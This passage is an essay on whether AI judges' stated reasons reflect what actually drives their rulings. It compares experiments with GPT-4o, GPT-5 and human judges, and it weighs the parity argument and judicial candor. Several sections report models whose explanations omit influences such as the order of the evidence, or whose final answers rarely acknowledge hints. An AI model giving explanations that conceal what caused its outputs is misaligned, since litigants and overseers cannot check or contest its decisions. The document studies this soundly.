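Most tests of whether a model's reasons are faithful don't include people, so they can't show whether a judge would have done better on the same case. A few researchers have partly addressed this by giving language models cases that judges had already decided in experiments. They mainly compared the rulings and paid less attention to the reasons.

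### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and his colleague Shivam Saran ran the best-known of these comparisons. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, and likewise varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant, the opposite of the judges' rulings. The model ruled like the law students who had decided the same case, and Posner and Saran call it a formalist.

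Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It still followed the precedent. When its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant. The post attributes this to the model's architecture, but the experiment shows only that the prompts they tried didn't work.

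GPT-4o may not have received exactly the same material as the judges. Posner and Saran describe the conditions as nearly identical, but Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that the model received a summary of the earlier decisions. The judges had the full precedent, and a reader can dismiss a court's remarks as made in passing only if she can see where they appear in the decision. If the summary just stated what the earlier court had held, it would have made the precedent harder to dismiss.

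GPT-4o's training data may also have included the case, since the tribunal's real judgments and Spamann and Klöhn's article were both public. Recall of the real outcome can't explain the result, because the model would then have ruled the same way whichever precedent it received. But the article describes the defendant's characteristics as legally irrelevant, so the model could have learned from it which facts to ignore.

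### GPT-5 and the car accident

For a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran turned to the car-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided for Klerman and Spamann. They gave it to GPT-5 and several other models. Computertrends reports these results:

| Decider | Legally correct choice of state law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
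| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* defines "correct" narrowly. In the Wyoming version, it meant applying the law of the state where the accident happened, and in the South Dakota version, the law of the state where both parties lived. Wyoming's rule leaves no real choice, but under South Dakota's open-ended standard the place of the accident is one of the connections courts weigh, so a judge who chose that state's law may have been using her discretion. Posner and Saran accept that some apparent inconsistency under a standard may be a deliberate effort to avoid a bad result.

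The scoring can also make 52% look like coin-tossing when the decisions weren't random. The parties never lived in the state where the accident happened, so a judge who applied the old place-of-accident rule everywhere would be right in all the Wyoming files and wrong in all the South Dakota files, and would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout could have reached 50% in the same way.

A perfect score proves more when the model has been run more times. The other models' scores are all consistent with 24 runs each, three for each of the eight versions of the file, but also with 48. With 24 runs, a model that went wrong one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of a perfect score. More runs would remove that doubt, but GPT-5 would still have decided only eight versions of one dispute, on one legal question. Researchers had also published the original experiment three years before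 GPT-5's release.

### Questions without an official answer

Choice of law has something close to a right answer, but the length of a prison sentence usually doesn't. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges chose in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, with sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The researchers concede that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they measured accuracy by distance from the judges' average. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did.

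This benchmark favors any decider who is consistent. If distance is squared, a decider's average distance from the judges' mean has two parts:

E = b² + s²

Here b is the gap between the decider's average sentence and the judges' average, and s² is the variance of the decider's sentences. For the judges as a group, b is zero by definition, so all of E comes from their disagreement. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 and their E is 8. A machine that always imposes 8 years has no variance and a b of 2, so its E is 4. By this measure the machine is more accurate than the judges, even though it gives every defendant two years more than their average.

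Consistency matters to the charge of rationalization. When two judges read the same file and one imposes four years and the other eight, the gravity of the crime can't explain the difference, yet each may cite it as the reason. A model that imposes nearly the same sentence every time it is given that file leaves no such difference to explain. It may still be biased, and a constant bias is harder to notice because its rulings on the same file barely differ.

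In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with members of the public and found uniformity and a possible bias. The questions covered 25 quantities that the law leaves to a standard of reasonableness, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half of the 500 human participants gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times.

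The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers, but on most questions they were less varied. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, which the researchers describe as treating a standard like a rule. On several questions, the models were also more generous to the government or to companies:

| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
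| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Barring a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues think the models' training data is unlikely to contain answers to such questions, but that seems doubtful for two of the questions. Statutes in several American states set the landlord's notice at 24 hours, and federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The models may have been repeating the law rather than favoring the government. The researchers had told the models to give a number without reasoning, so the answers don't show which explanation is right.

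### The official story

Posner drew on his experiments when he gave the University of Chicago's annual Ryerson Lecture in April 2026. The Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he argued that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, but have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. If the realists were right that opinions do not describe how judges decide, a model trained on opinions will learn to imitate how judges justify their decisions, not how they make them. Posner calls this the paradox of the official story.

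The failure of the prompts is probably the best evidence for this argument. If GPT-4o had learned how judges really behave, but followed the precedent because it treated that as its task, it should have answered differently when Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, but it didn't.

Katz and Zamir (2026) had slightly more success in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in cases where following a legal rule conflicted with doing justice. The models became somewhat less formalist when asked to predict judges' decisions or told to consider sympathy for a party, but they stayed far more rigid than people. They seem to have learned only a little about how judges depart from rules.

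Models also probably learn more than the textbook account of the law. Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. Textbooks teach that negligence depends mainly on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The human participants cared more about whether the person had behaved as others do, and the models reproduced this pattern. The studies may have been in the models' training data, and laypeople are not judges, but the results show that a model can reproduce patterns that contradict the textbook account.

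Even the opinions contain more than the judges' stated reasons. Herman Oliphant found his pattern in promises not to compete by reading reported cases, and a model trained on the same reports could in principle learn it. Exposure to opinions alone also can't explain flawless formalism, because GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on a great many of them too, and it got the car accident case right only half the time.

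### Whether a judge should follow the official story

One answer to Posner is that judges are legally required to follow the official story. A general's contempt for a tribunal has no bearing on whether he aided a crime, and a ruling that depends on it is wrong by the court's own standards. If the realists showed that judges often depart from those standards, that is a reason to criticize judges, not to build machines that do the same.

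Posner and Saran, quoted in Computertrends, reply that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule that would lead to a bad decision. Their own experiments support this only weakly. In the car-accident case, neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party, so the judges' departures from the law do not look much like mercy. Posner said in his lecture that some of the judges made factual or legal errors. Klerman and Spamann reported in their earlier draft that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to cap it, which looks more like deliberate leniency.

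Katz and Zamir provide a stronger argument for human judges. The people in their experiments weighed the rule against the injustice it would cause. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. A model told to follow the law would probably rule against the tenant in intensive care, who could not give the paper notice her lease required, while a model told to decide by justice would probably rule for her. Whoever wrote the instruction would therefore have largely decided her case. A human judge could excuse her and still enforce the lease against a tenant who merely forgot to give notice.

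In his lecture, Posner said that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, partly for reasons that these experiments can't test. An experienced judge has watched hundreds of witnesses and knows when a lawyer is overstating a case. That experience was of little use in the war-crimes appeal, which had agreed facts and a single legal question.

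Posner also doubts that anyone could easily reproduce the institutions around a judge, such as the hierarchy of courts and the political pressures courts respond to. He expects judges to use AI quietly rather than be replaced by it. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He could hold that preference even if judges were no more accurate than models and no more honest about their reasons.

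### What a formalist model may leave out

GPT-4o's reasons were better than the judges' on one point. When it mentioned the sympathetic facts about the defendant, it called them irrelevant, and changing the defendant did not change its rulings, so those statements pass the counterfactual test of stated reasons. The judges' reasons left out the defendant's influence on their rulings, though GPT-4o had no such influence to leave out.

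A model's explanation may omit influences other than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn varied character because they suspected it would sway people, and a model that is unaffected by it can still be affected by factors nobody thought to vary. Posner accepts this, saying of models' legal arguments that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, adapted a task in which people had judged simplified criminal cases. They varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and whether the decider had to give an interim judgment of guilt before the final one. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments. Giving an interim judgment also affected them, but not in the same way as it had affected people's. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects, and better prompts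 did not reliably remove them in either model.

Changing the format of a question about what a legal text means could also lead a model to a very different conclusion, according to *Not ready for the bench* (2025). No judicial opinion would cite the format of a question, or the order of the evidence, as a ground for a ruling. GPT-4o could therefore convict a defendant because the prosecution's evidence came last, even if its opinion accurately stated that his politics played no part.

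Katz and Zamir also found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, though it did affect people's. One explanation is that the models had already reached their answers, and the reasons played no part in reaching them. Another is that the models were already following the rule, so reasons could not make them follow it much more closely, even if reasons do affect their answers in harder cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the models cases in which a first reaction is likely to be wrong, as Zhuang Liu did with Chinese judges when he told them about Ms. Long's bribe.

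## The argument that machine reasons are no worse than human ones

Even if a model's written reasons play no part in producing its answers, defenders of AI judges can deny that this counts against the machine, because experiments have caught judges leaving out what moved them too. The parity argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Judges' stated reasons do not reliably name what caused their decisions.
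2. People accept judges' opinions all the same.
3. A machine's stated reasons are no less faithful than a judge's.
4. No other difference between judges and machines makes unfaithful reasons worse when they come from a machine.
5. So unfaithful reasons are no ground for rejecting AI judges.

The conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Someone could accept it and still reject AI judges for inventing precedents, or hold that only a human official should send people to prison. The evidence for the first premise is fairly good for close cases and findings of fact, but weak for routine cases. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

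### From a double standard to universal inscrutability

In 2019, John Zerilli and three colleagues objected to proposals that would hold machines to a higher standard of transparency than people. A committee of the House of Lords had recently declared it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human deciders can't meet that standard either, since judges rely on intuition, may be wrong about their own motives, and make findings about witnesses that appeal courts seldom overturn. In a published reply, *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill reduces their case to two premises: opaque machines are at least as transparent as human deciders, and if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency of them.

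The parity argument depends on human and machine reasons being equally faithful, which doesn't follow from judges and machines being equally opaque. Two deciders can be equally hard to see into, and their reasons equally hard to check, while one gives much more accurate reasons than the other.

The black box problem is the difficulty of knowing how an AI system reached its answer. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *The black box problem revisited*, call it superficial because they think it treats four separate issues as one, including opacity, strangeness and unpredictability. Separating them is useful because a process can be opaque without being strange. For example, a tenant can't see into her judge's brain, but she can guess what might annoy him because she has lived among people all her life.

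In administrative law, which governs decisions by public agencies, a similar view is called the universal inscrutability argument. Nobody knows in mechanical detail how either a brain or a language model makes a legal decision, so, the argument goes, an agency that uses a model owes people no more explanation than the law already requires. Sarid and Ben-Zvi replied in 2023 that the law has always required motivating reasons, the considerations that favored a decision and that the official actually took into account, rather than a description of anyone's brain. People can ask an official for these reasons and question her answers.

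Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, agree that brain chemistry is irrelevant, but they deny that a justification needs a motive. They argue that an agency gives reasons to justify a decision, not to explain the person who made it. An official asked to elaborate has to reconstruct the institution's reasons rather than her own. A machine that states those reasons as well as she does would therefore satisfy the law.

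Judging a decision by its stated reasons works for an office that applies a fixed income limit, because the claimant can check the arithmetic. It works less well where the decider has discretion. Suppose a program refuses a man a license and cites his lack of experience, which is a lawful ground, but his address tipped the decision. Another applicant with the same experience and a better address gets a license. Slosser and Olsen want institutions that can guard against persuasive but false explanations, yet they also hold that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and the refusal letter passes that test.

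### An honest judge who is unsure of the law

All these versions depend on human failings or on what we don't understand about the brain. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) gives a version that depends on neither. The judges she describes are honest, know their own reasons, and have good ones, but their opinions still don't match how they decided.

According to Cox, people who ask why a court ruled as it did want a description of the considerations that actually led to the ruling, which she calls the operative reasons. They also want a justification that matches this description. She calls a matching pair an aligned explanation. Critics of AI judges say that machines can't give one, either because nobody can follow the program's rules or because those rules make no intuitive sense as reasons. Cox doesn't assess that claim, but argues that good judges often can't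 give an aligned explanation either.

The cause is normative uncertainty, meaning doubt about what one ought to do, which a judge can have even when she knows everything that happened in a case. Cox assumes that it makes sense to say a judge should have decided otherwise, that a conscientious judge tries to decide as she ought, and that judges act rationally, or ought to.

In her invented case, *Primo v. Turner*, a driverless car is speeding toward a busy intersection where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher in a coffee shop, can hack the car but can only make it swerve right, where Primo is riding his bicycle. She does, and the car hits Primo instead. Primo sues her for battery. Turner relies mainly on public necessity, a defense for people who cause harm to prevent a greater harm to the public.

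The judge thinks each of two complete theories of how he ought to decide has a 50% chance of being correct. Under the first, Turner must pay, because the necessity defense doesn't cover using a person as a mere means of saving others. Under the second, necessity is a complete defense and the law on this is plain. Each theory's ruling is an obvious and serious mistake under the other.

| Possible ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
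|---|---|---|
| For Primo, because Turner used him as a means | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defense | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner on the same ground, admitting that a coin settled it | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The judge has no reason to prefer either of the first two rulings, so he may rationally flip a coin, and it comes up for Turner. If he says in his opinion that the coin decided the case, he issues the third ruling, which is wrong under either theory because both hold that the case is not a toss-up. If he leaves the coin out, he keeps an even chance of having given the right ruling for the right reason. He omits what settled the case because he is trying to get the opinion right.

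Cox accepts that flipping a coin is fanciful. A judge might instead break the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss, but he still couldn't say so in his opinion. On the first theory, such an opinion would imply that people may use your body as long as you have good health insurance, and on the second it would distort a simple doctrine. Cox argues that the same problem arises when a judge leans toward one theory and weighs the chance of a mistake against its seriousness.

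The second tie-breaker seems to me more troubling than the coin, because Primo could have argued about it. If he had known that his insurance mattered, he could have told the court he had none.

Judge Mann, as Cox calls him, fails the counterfactual test of stated reasons, because a different toss would have changed the winner and he doesn't mention the toss in his opinion. But the ground he gives also affected the outcome. If neither theory had recognized necessity as a defense, Turner would have lost without a toss. Mann's opinion is incomplete and overstates his confidence, but that is a milder fault than fixing the facts to suit the result, as one trial judge told Jerome Frank he had done.

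The case also depends on both theories condemning an admission of doubt. Judges sometimes write that a question is close and then answer it, so the loser learns a good deal, even if he doesn't learn about the coin. Cox agrees that judges sometimes reveal their uncertainty, but thinks they suffer for it. She cites Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote that he knew an obscene film when he saw it, and later regretted the line. Nobody seems to have counted how often judges are as torn as Judge Mann, or how often they hide it.

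Cox argues that the problem extends to easy cases. When a tenant gives notice on paper, a judge who follows the literal words of a lease and one who follows its purpose will both rule for her, perhaps in the same words. Their opinions don't show which theory either judge holds, and the difference appears only when a tenant gives notice by text message. Similarly, a machine can get easy cases right without revealing its real objective.

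Cox has refuted those opponents of the parity argument who prefer judges because judges can always give an aligned explanation. She hasn't refuted opponents who claim only that judges do so more often than machines, because she compares judges with an ideal rather than with machines.

### Whether a machine would at least decide better

Defenders of AI judges often make a second argument. The law professors Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese contend that objections about bias or dignity establish only a right to a better decision, not to a human one. On their view, if a machine is biased, its developers should fix it, and if it then does better than people, courts should use it. Cox thinks normative uncertainty weakens this argument too, because the argument assumes that somebody knows what "better" means.

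Programmers who don't know might pick the theory they find most plausible and build it in. Cox imagines them doing this with a machine called Chief Justice Robot and describes two cases in which it goes wrong.

In the first, the programmers are 51% confident in a theory that permits a ruling for either side, and 49% confident in one that permits a ruling only for the plaintiff. Both theories therefore permit ruling for the plaintiff. But a machine that follows only the favored theory may well rule for the defendant, which runs a large risk of error for no benefit.

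In the second case, they are 90% confident in a theory that favors the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. The other theory, at 10%, treats a ruling for the defendant as a huge one. Suppose a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one 50. The expected costs are:

Ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 50 = 5

A machine with the 90% theory built in rules for the defendant anyway. A judge who takes her doubts seriously would not.

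My numbers put both theories' mistakes on one scale, but the theories may not share a scale, or may not measure mistakes in degrees at all. Cox acknowledges this problem and says that nobody has solved it. So human judges have no correct method either, and a judge who always applies her favorite theory makes exactly the same mistake as the machine.

Judges do have the freedom to postpone decisions. Cox calls how much one settles at once the "scope of choice." For driving, she thinks it makes sense to settle a lot in advance. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because they'll end up in the ditch, and a car that follows this rule may be worth having even if it can't cope with a kangaroo. Courts exist partly to handle cases that the rules didn't foresee. She concedes, though, that a judge who gives reasons also commits herself beyond the case in front of her.

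Cox gave her robot programmed rules to keep the example simple. A language model has no single theory written into it, though it may have one in practice. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments mostly pursued law or justice, whichever the prompt named, which looks a lot like having somebody else's choice built in. Cox is more hopeful about systems that engineers design to be unsure of their objectives and to ask people questions. She also suggests that judges could use language models to think through their own doubts.

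### Comparing judges' disclosures with machines'

The third premise, that machine reasons are no less faithful than human ones, is a claim about quantities that hardly anyone has measured in comparable ways. A careless comparison could make the machines look better. None of the judges who upheld Vuković's conviction mentioned his politics or his contempt for the tribunal, whereas when hints changed the answers of twelve open-weight models, the models acknowledged them between 40% and 90% of the time.

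But those figures come from very different tests. The models were answering exam questions, and using the hints was often not embarrassing. The higher figures also come from chains of thought. In their final answers, which are closer to a published opinion, the models acknowledged the hint only 28.6% of the time by one count. The human figure is based on fourteen sets of reasons, and the effect that those judges failed to disclose was much smaller when researchers repeated the experiment in other countries.

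A fair test would give judges and models the same case files, change the same fact, and require opinions of the same length. No judge can rule on both versions with a fresh mind, but researchers could still calculate the minimum share of opinions that leave out a decisive fact. Suppose changing a tenant's nationality moves the share of rulings in her favor by 20 percentage points, and 5% of the judges' opinions give nationality as a reason. At least 20 in 100 judges would have ruled differently on the other version, and at most 5 of them gave nationality as a reason, so at least 15 in 100 opinions left out a decisive fact. Researchers could calculate the same minimum for a model, allowing for its variation from run to run, and compare the two.

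The result would probably depend on which fact was tested. GPT-4o ignored the general's character, which appeared to sway the American judges, but the order of the evidence affected its judgments. Until someone runs such tests on many kinds of fact, we can only guess whether the third premise is true.

### What a shared fault excuses

Even if measurements showed that machines' reasons were no worse than judges', a tenant who lost because her judge disliked her would still have a complaint, whether or not a machine would have treated her better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, says the parity argument "proves too much". If neither judges nor machines decide for the reasons they give, that undermines the legal process whoever runs it, and doesn't give us a reason to prefer machines. Cox similarly tells readers who feel uneasy about machines'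 explanations that they should feel uneasy about judges' too.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to decide the tenant's case. When a court must choose between two deciders with the same fault, that fault is no reason to prefer either. I think that is right, and the parity argument amounts to no more than this. But it means the second premise supports less than it seems to. People may accept judges' opinions because they think them good enough, or because they have never had an alternative. In the latter case, their acceptance is resignation and doesn't set a standard for new machines to meet.

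It also matters whether the fault is as fixable in machines as in judges. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. One could say the same of faithfulness. If engineers could build a model whose explanations reliably identified what caused its outputs, judges' inability to do the same would be a poor excuse for buying one whose explanations don't.

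### Familiar and unfamiliar influences

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but disputes that this justifies treating them equally. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. People evolved slowly in similar surroundings. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes can contain things that no human's would. His most dramatic example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. He also gives the more ordinary example of discrimination, where people will continue to be racist in predictable ways but a machine may be racist in new ways that are also concealed in new ways.

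A lawyer tells her client to dress neatly and be polite to the judge because everyone knows that rudeness can lose a case, even if the opinion gives other reasons. She therefore discounts the opinion a little when she reads it. She has no similar knowledge of what sways a model. Few lawyers would think to worry about which party's argument comes first, yet in Suttle and Lillis's experiment the order often changed the winner for some models.

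Still, people are worse at this discounting than Hill's argument requires. The law professors whom Spamann surveyed guessed wrong about what would sway the judges in the war-crimes case, and the shoppers with the stockings were wrong even about the reasons for their own choices. Judges also aren't very uniform, if the New York magistrates who treated accused vagrants so differently saw similar people. The psychology that litigants share with judges gives them some protection, but nobody has measured how much.

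Another difference, which doesn't depend on how strange models are, is that one model may repeat the same error across many cases. Suppose 1,000 tenants sue in a state with fifty judges, and hidden influences lead the judges to decide 5% of the cases wrongly. One judge distrusts the young, another is short-tempered before lunch, and the 50 victims have little in common. If one model decides all the cases with the same error rate, the 50 victims may all be tenants whose arguments came second. Appealing to another judge gives a tenant a decent chance of avoiding the first judge's bias, but appealing to the same model probably doesn't. Choosing a different model may not help much either if models share tendencies, as nearly all of them did when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering.

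Zerilli and colleagues considered the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They answered that a supreme court does too, and that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. But a supreme court affects other people's cases mainly through a published rule, which lawyers can read and attack, while a hidden bias in a model spreads without anyone publishing it.

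Defenders argue more persuasively that a recurring bias is easier to find and correct. An auditor can run ten thousand altered files through a model and ask its developer to fix what she finds, but she can't do the same with fifty judges. This is an advantage for machines, but it depends on the auditor thinking of the right thing to alter and being allowed to test the model before it has decided many cases.

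### A right result for the wrong kind of reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi would reject AI judges even if they made no mistakes. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that makes the same perfect predictions from patterns in earlier texts. Each takes a judge's job and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only say that particles lay in a certain arrangement, and the monster can only say that certain characters tend to follow others. Neither has told him why he *ought* to pay, so he may laugh off the order and keep his money.

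This wouldn't matter if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, since her forecasts also rest on causes and correlations. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a court's ruling must rest on the kind of reason that could justify it. The reason needn't be good. A judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets his standard, because "there is a rule that says so" is at least an attempt at justification. He thinks all AI of today's type fails, however accurate it becomes, because it works by correlation. He would also object to the payment orders that judges in many places already copy from a program's output.

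The law professor Eugene Volokh argues that once AI judges write persuasive legal arguments, there will be little reason to prefer humans for most legal questions. He requires only that the machine give reasons supporting its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases several results are defensible and none is correct in advance. The court's choice is right partly because it came from a fair process, he says, and he thinks a process that decides by reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations and adds the reasons later. A human judge could review each ruling afresh, but then using the machine would save no work.

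One objection is that judges' reasons are only brain activity. He answers that this compares the wrong things, because brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, while judges reason consciously about rules, at a higher level. Another objection is that judges may not know their own reasons. He replies that this calls for humility, but that people can still tell much better outcomes from worse ones, even in advance.

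A defender of machine reasons can apply the point about higher levels to machines too. If conscious reasoning about a precedent counts even though neurons carry it out, it isn't obvious why a model's written reasoning can't count even though arithmetic carries it out. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that algorithms reduce to what happens in their circuits and that minds don't reduce to what happens in the brain, but philosophers still disagree about minds. The experiments on chains of thought suggest a less sweeping view, since the written steps seem to help determine the answer on logic problems but perhaps have little effect where the answer was already predictable.

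His description of AI as a forecaster of human rulings also does not fully fit current models. Some developers reward models for correct answers rather than for matching what people would write. GPT-4o kept following the precedent when researchers asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule.

He admits that juries are the hardest case for his view, because they deliver verdicts without giving reasons and the jurors may not agree on why they reached them. He suggests that only questions of law need the right kind of reason, in which case a machine could perhaps serve as a juror. Frank would have found it odd to relax the standard for questions of fact, since he thought courts went wrong most often on the facts.

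### Due consideration of the person judged

Some philosophers object to AI judges because they think a court owes due consideration to the people it judges. On this view, whoever decides the case must attend to the particular tenant and what she has to say, and a correct ruling with good reasons doesn't make up for failing to do so. If they are right, the fourth premise is doubtful, because consideration comes before the decision, while faithfulness concerns the report written afterwards. Hutcheson read all the papers and brooded over them before he had his hunch, so he had considered both sides even if his opinion misreported why the winner won.

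Cox describes similar objections from legal writers, who say that machines treat people as statistics, miss any feature that nobody thought to include, and leave no one to ask for mercy. One of their examples is Catherine Taylor, whom an agency refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file. The mistake came to light because one conscientious person checked.

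According to Cox, Huq answers that many human decisions don't treat people as individuals either, that an official can process a claimant like a number as easily as a machine can, and that correcting the machine may do more good in the long run than reviewing single cases. Cox thinks normative uncertainty gives the objectors a reply. A machine with one theory built in can't respond when a litigant brings up something that matters only on a theory the designers rejected, even if it matters so much on that theory that a rational judge would change her ruling.

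Whether a language model could give due consideration depends on what the phrase means. If it means that the ruling responds to what the tenant says, researchers can test for it by changing what she says. A model might do well, since it can read the whole file, which judges in the war-crimes experiment had less than an hour to skim. If due consideration means the attention of another person, a model can't give it, but a judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading the briefs doesn't give it either.

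## The duty of judges to give their real reasons

One answer to the parity argument is that judges, unlike machines, owe the public honest reasons and can be blamed when they don't give them. Lawyers call this duty judicial candor. Almost everyone favors it. The law professor David Shapiro asked in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) who would be "Grinch-like enough" to argue against it. But people disagree about how much candor judges owe.

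### Three grades of candor

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) distinguishes several duties that are often all called "candor." The least demanding is sincerity, which requires a judge to believe what she intentionally says. A stricter duty also forbids her to knowingly mislead readers by leaving something out. The strictest requires her to disclose everything she believes is relevant to the decision.

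Schwartzman illustrates the difference between the first two with a story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed past. He believed what he said, so he was sincere, but he meant to mislead them.

The second and third can differ when judges sit together. Suppose three appeal judges agree that the tenant who gave notice by text message should win. The judge writing the opinion would like to hold that any message a landlord actually reads is valid notice. Her colleagues reject that and will sign only an opinion that extends the email precedent to texts. She thinks either ground is enough, so she writes the narrower opinion and leaves out the ground she prefers. She believes what she wrote and hasn't misled anyone about the basis of the court's judgment, but she hasn't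 disclosed all her reasons.

Shapiro thought judges owe the first two duties, but he rejected a duty of full disclosure because a reader could always demand a deeper explanation. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, largely agrees but adds that a judge must try to help readers understand how she could consider her reasons legally adequate. In a 1989 case about whether Congress could let people sue states in federal court, Justice Byron White cast the deciding vote. On the constitutional question, he wrote only that he agreed with a colleague's conclusion but not with much of his reasoning. White may have been honest, but a lower court could learn almost nothing from his explanation.

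Fallon treats anything beyond these minimum duties as an ideal that good judges approach but often miss. The ideal includes searching for weaknesses in one's own argument and disclosing the moral or policy views that influenced the ruling. He once thought Supreme Court justices who hid such views broke their duty. He now thinks they usually don't, provided they sincerely believe the legal reasons are enough on their own. If a judge thinks her legal reasons would be inadequate without a moral judgment, she has to say so.

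### Why judges owe it

Schwartzman bases the duty on respect for the people a judgment binds. A court can take a tenant's money or send a man to prison, and often these people did not choose to be in court. They can understand reasons, so the court owes them reasons they could in principle accept. Litigants seem to want reasons. Ruth Bader Ginsburg recalled that her appeals court in Washington offered an immediate decision to parties willing to do without an opinion, and that no one accepted in nearly five years.

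The philosopher Martin Golding objected that sincerity has nothing to do with whether a decision is justified. If the email precedent covers text messages, the ruling for the tenant is sound whether or not the judge believes it does. Schwartzman concedes this, but replies that judges are more likely to find adequate reasons when they offer only reasons they believe. That is plausible, though a clever judge arguing against her convictions might write the better opinion. He argues more persuasively that insincere reasons misdirect criticism, because a lawyer who refutes the stated argument hasn't addressed the one the judge relied on.

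This is also why candor can check power. If a judge who secretly followed the rule that criminal defendants always lose were to announce it, public outcry would stop her from applying it. An elected politician who says one thing and does another may lose the next election, but a federal judge holds office for life. Krotoszynski (2022) draws this contrast in criticizing what he calls constitutional makeweights, in areas including the respect judges owe to precedent. He cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that the legitimacy of a constitutional court's judgment depends on the quality and sincerity of its reasons.

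More practically, later courts rely on the reasons an opinion gives. Suppose an appeals court writes that the email precedent covers texts, but was really moved by the tenant's illness. A trial judge who follows the opinion will rule for a healthy tenant and may be reversed. Shapiro and Fallon both value opinions in which judges admit how strong the other side's argument was, since these also show later courts where the reasoning might fail.

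### The case for exceptions

Scott Idleman, a law professor who wrote the fullest case against a strict duty of candor, argued in 1995 that candor competes with other things courts need, above all public acceptance of their rulings. People may be more willing to obey a unanimous court than a divided one, and judges sometimes have to keep their doubts to themselves to reach unanimity. Historians have found evidence that Justice Stanley Reed joined *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools, only to make the Court unanimous, though he still thought the decision was wrong. By Fallon's standard, Reed broke his duty unless the case was important enough to excuse him.

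Many readers will be glad that he did. But it isn't clear that his silence achieved its purpose, since Schwartzman points out that much of the South resisted the ruling on a massive scale anyway. Nobody can say how much worse the resistance would have been if the ruling's opponents had had a dissent to quote.

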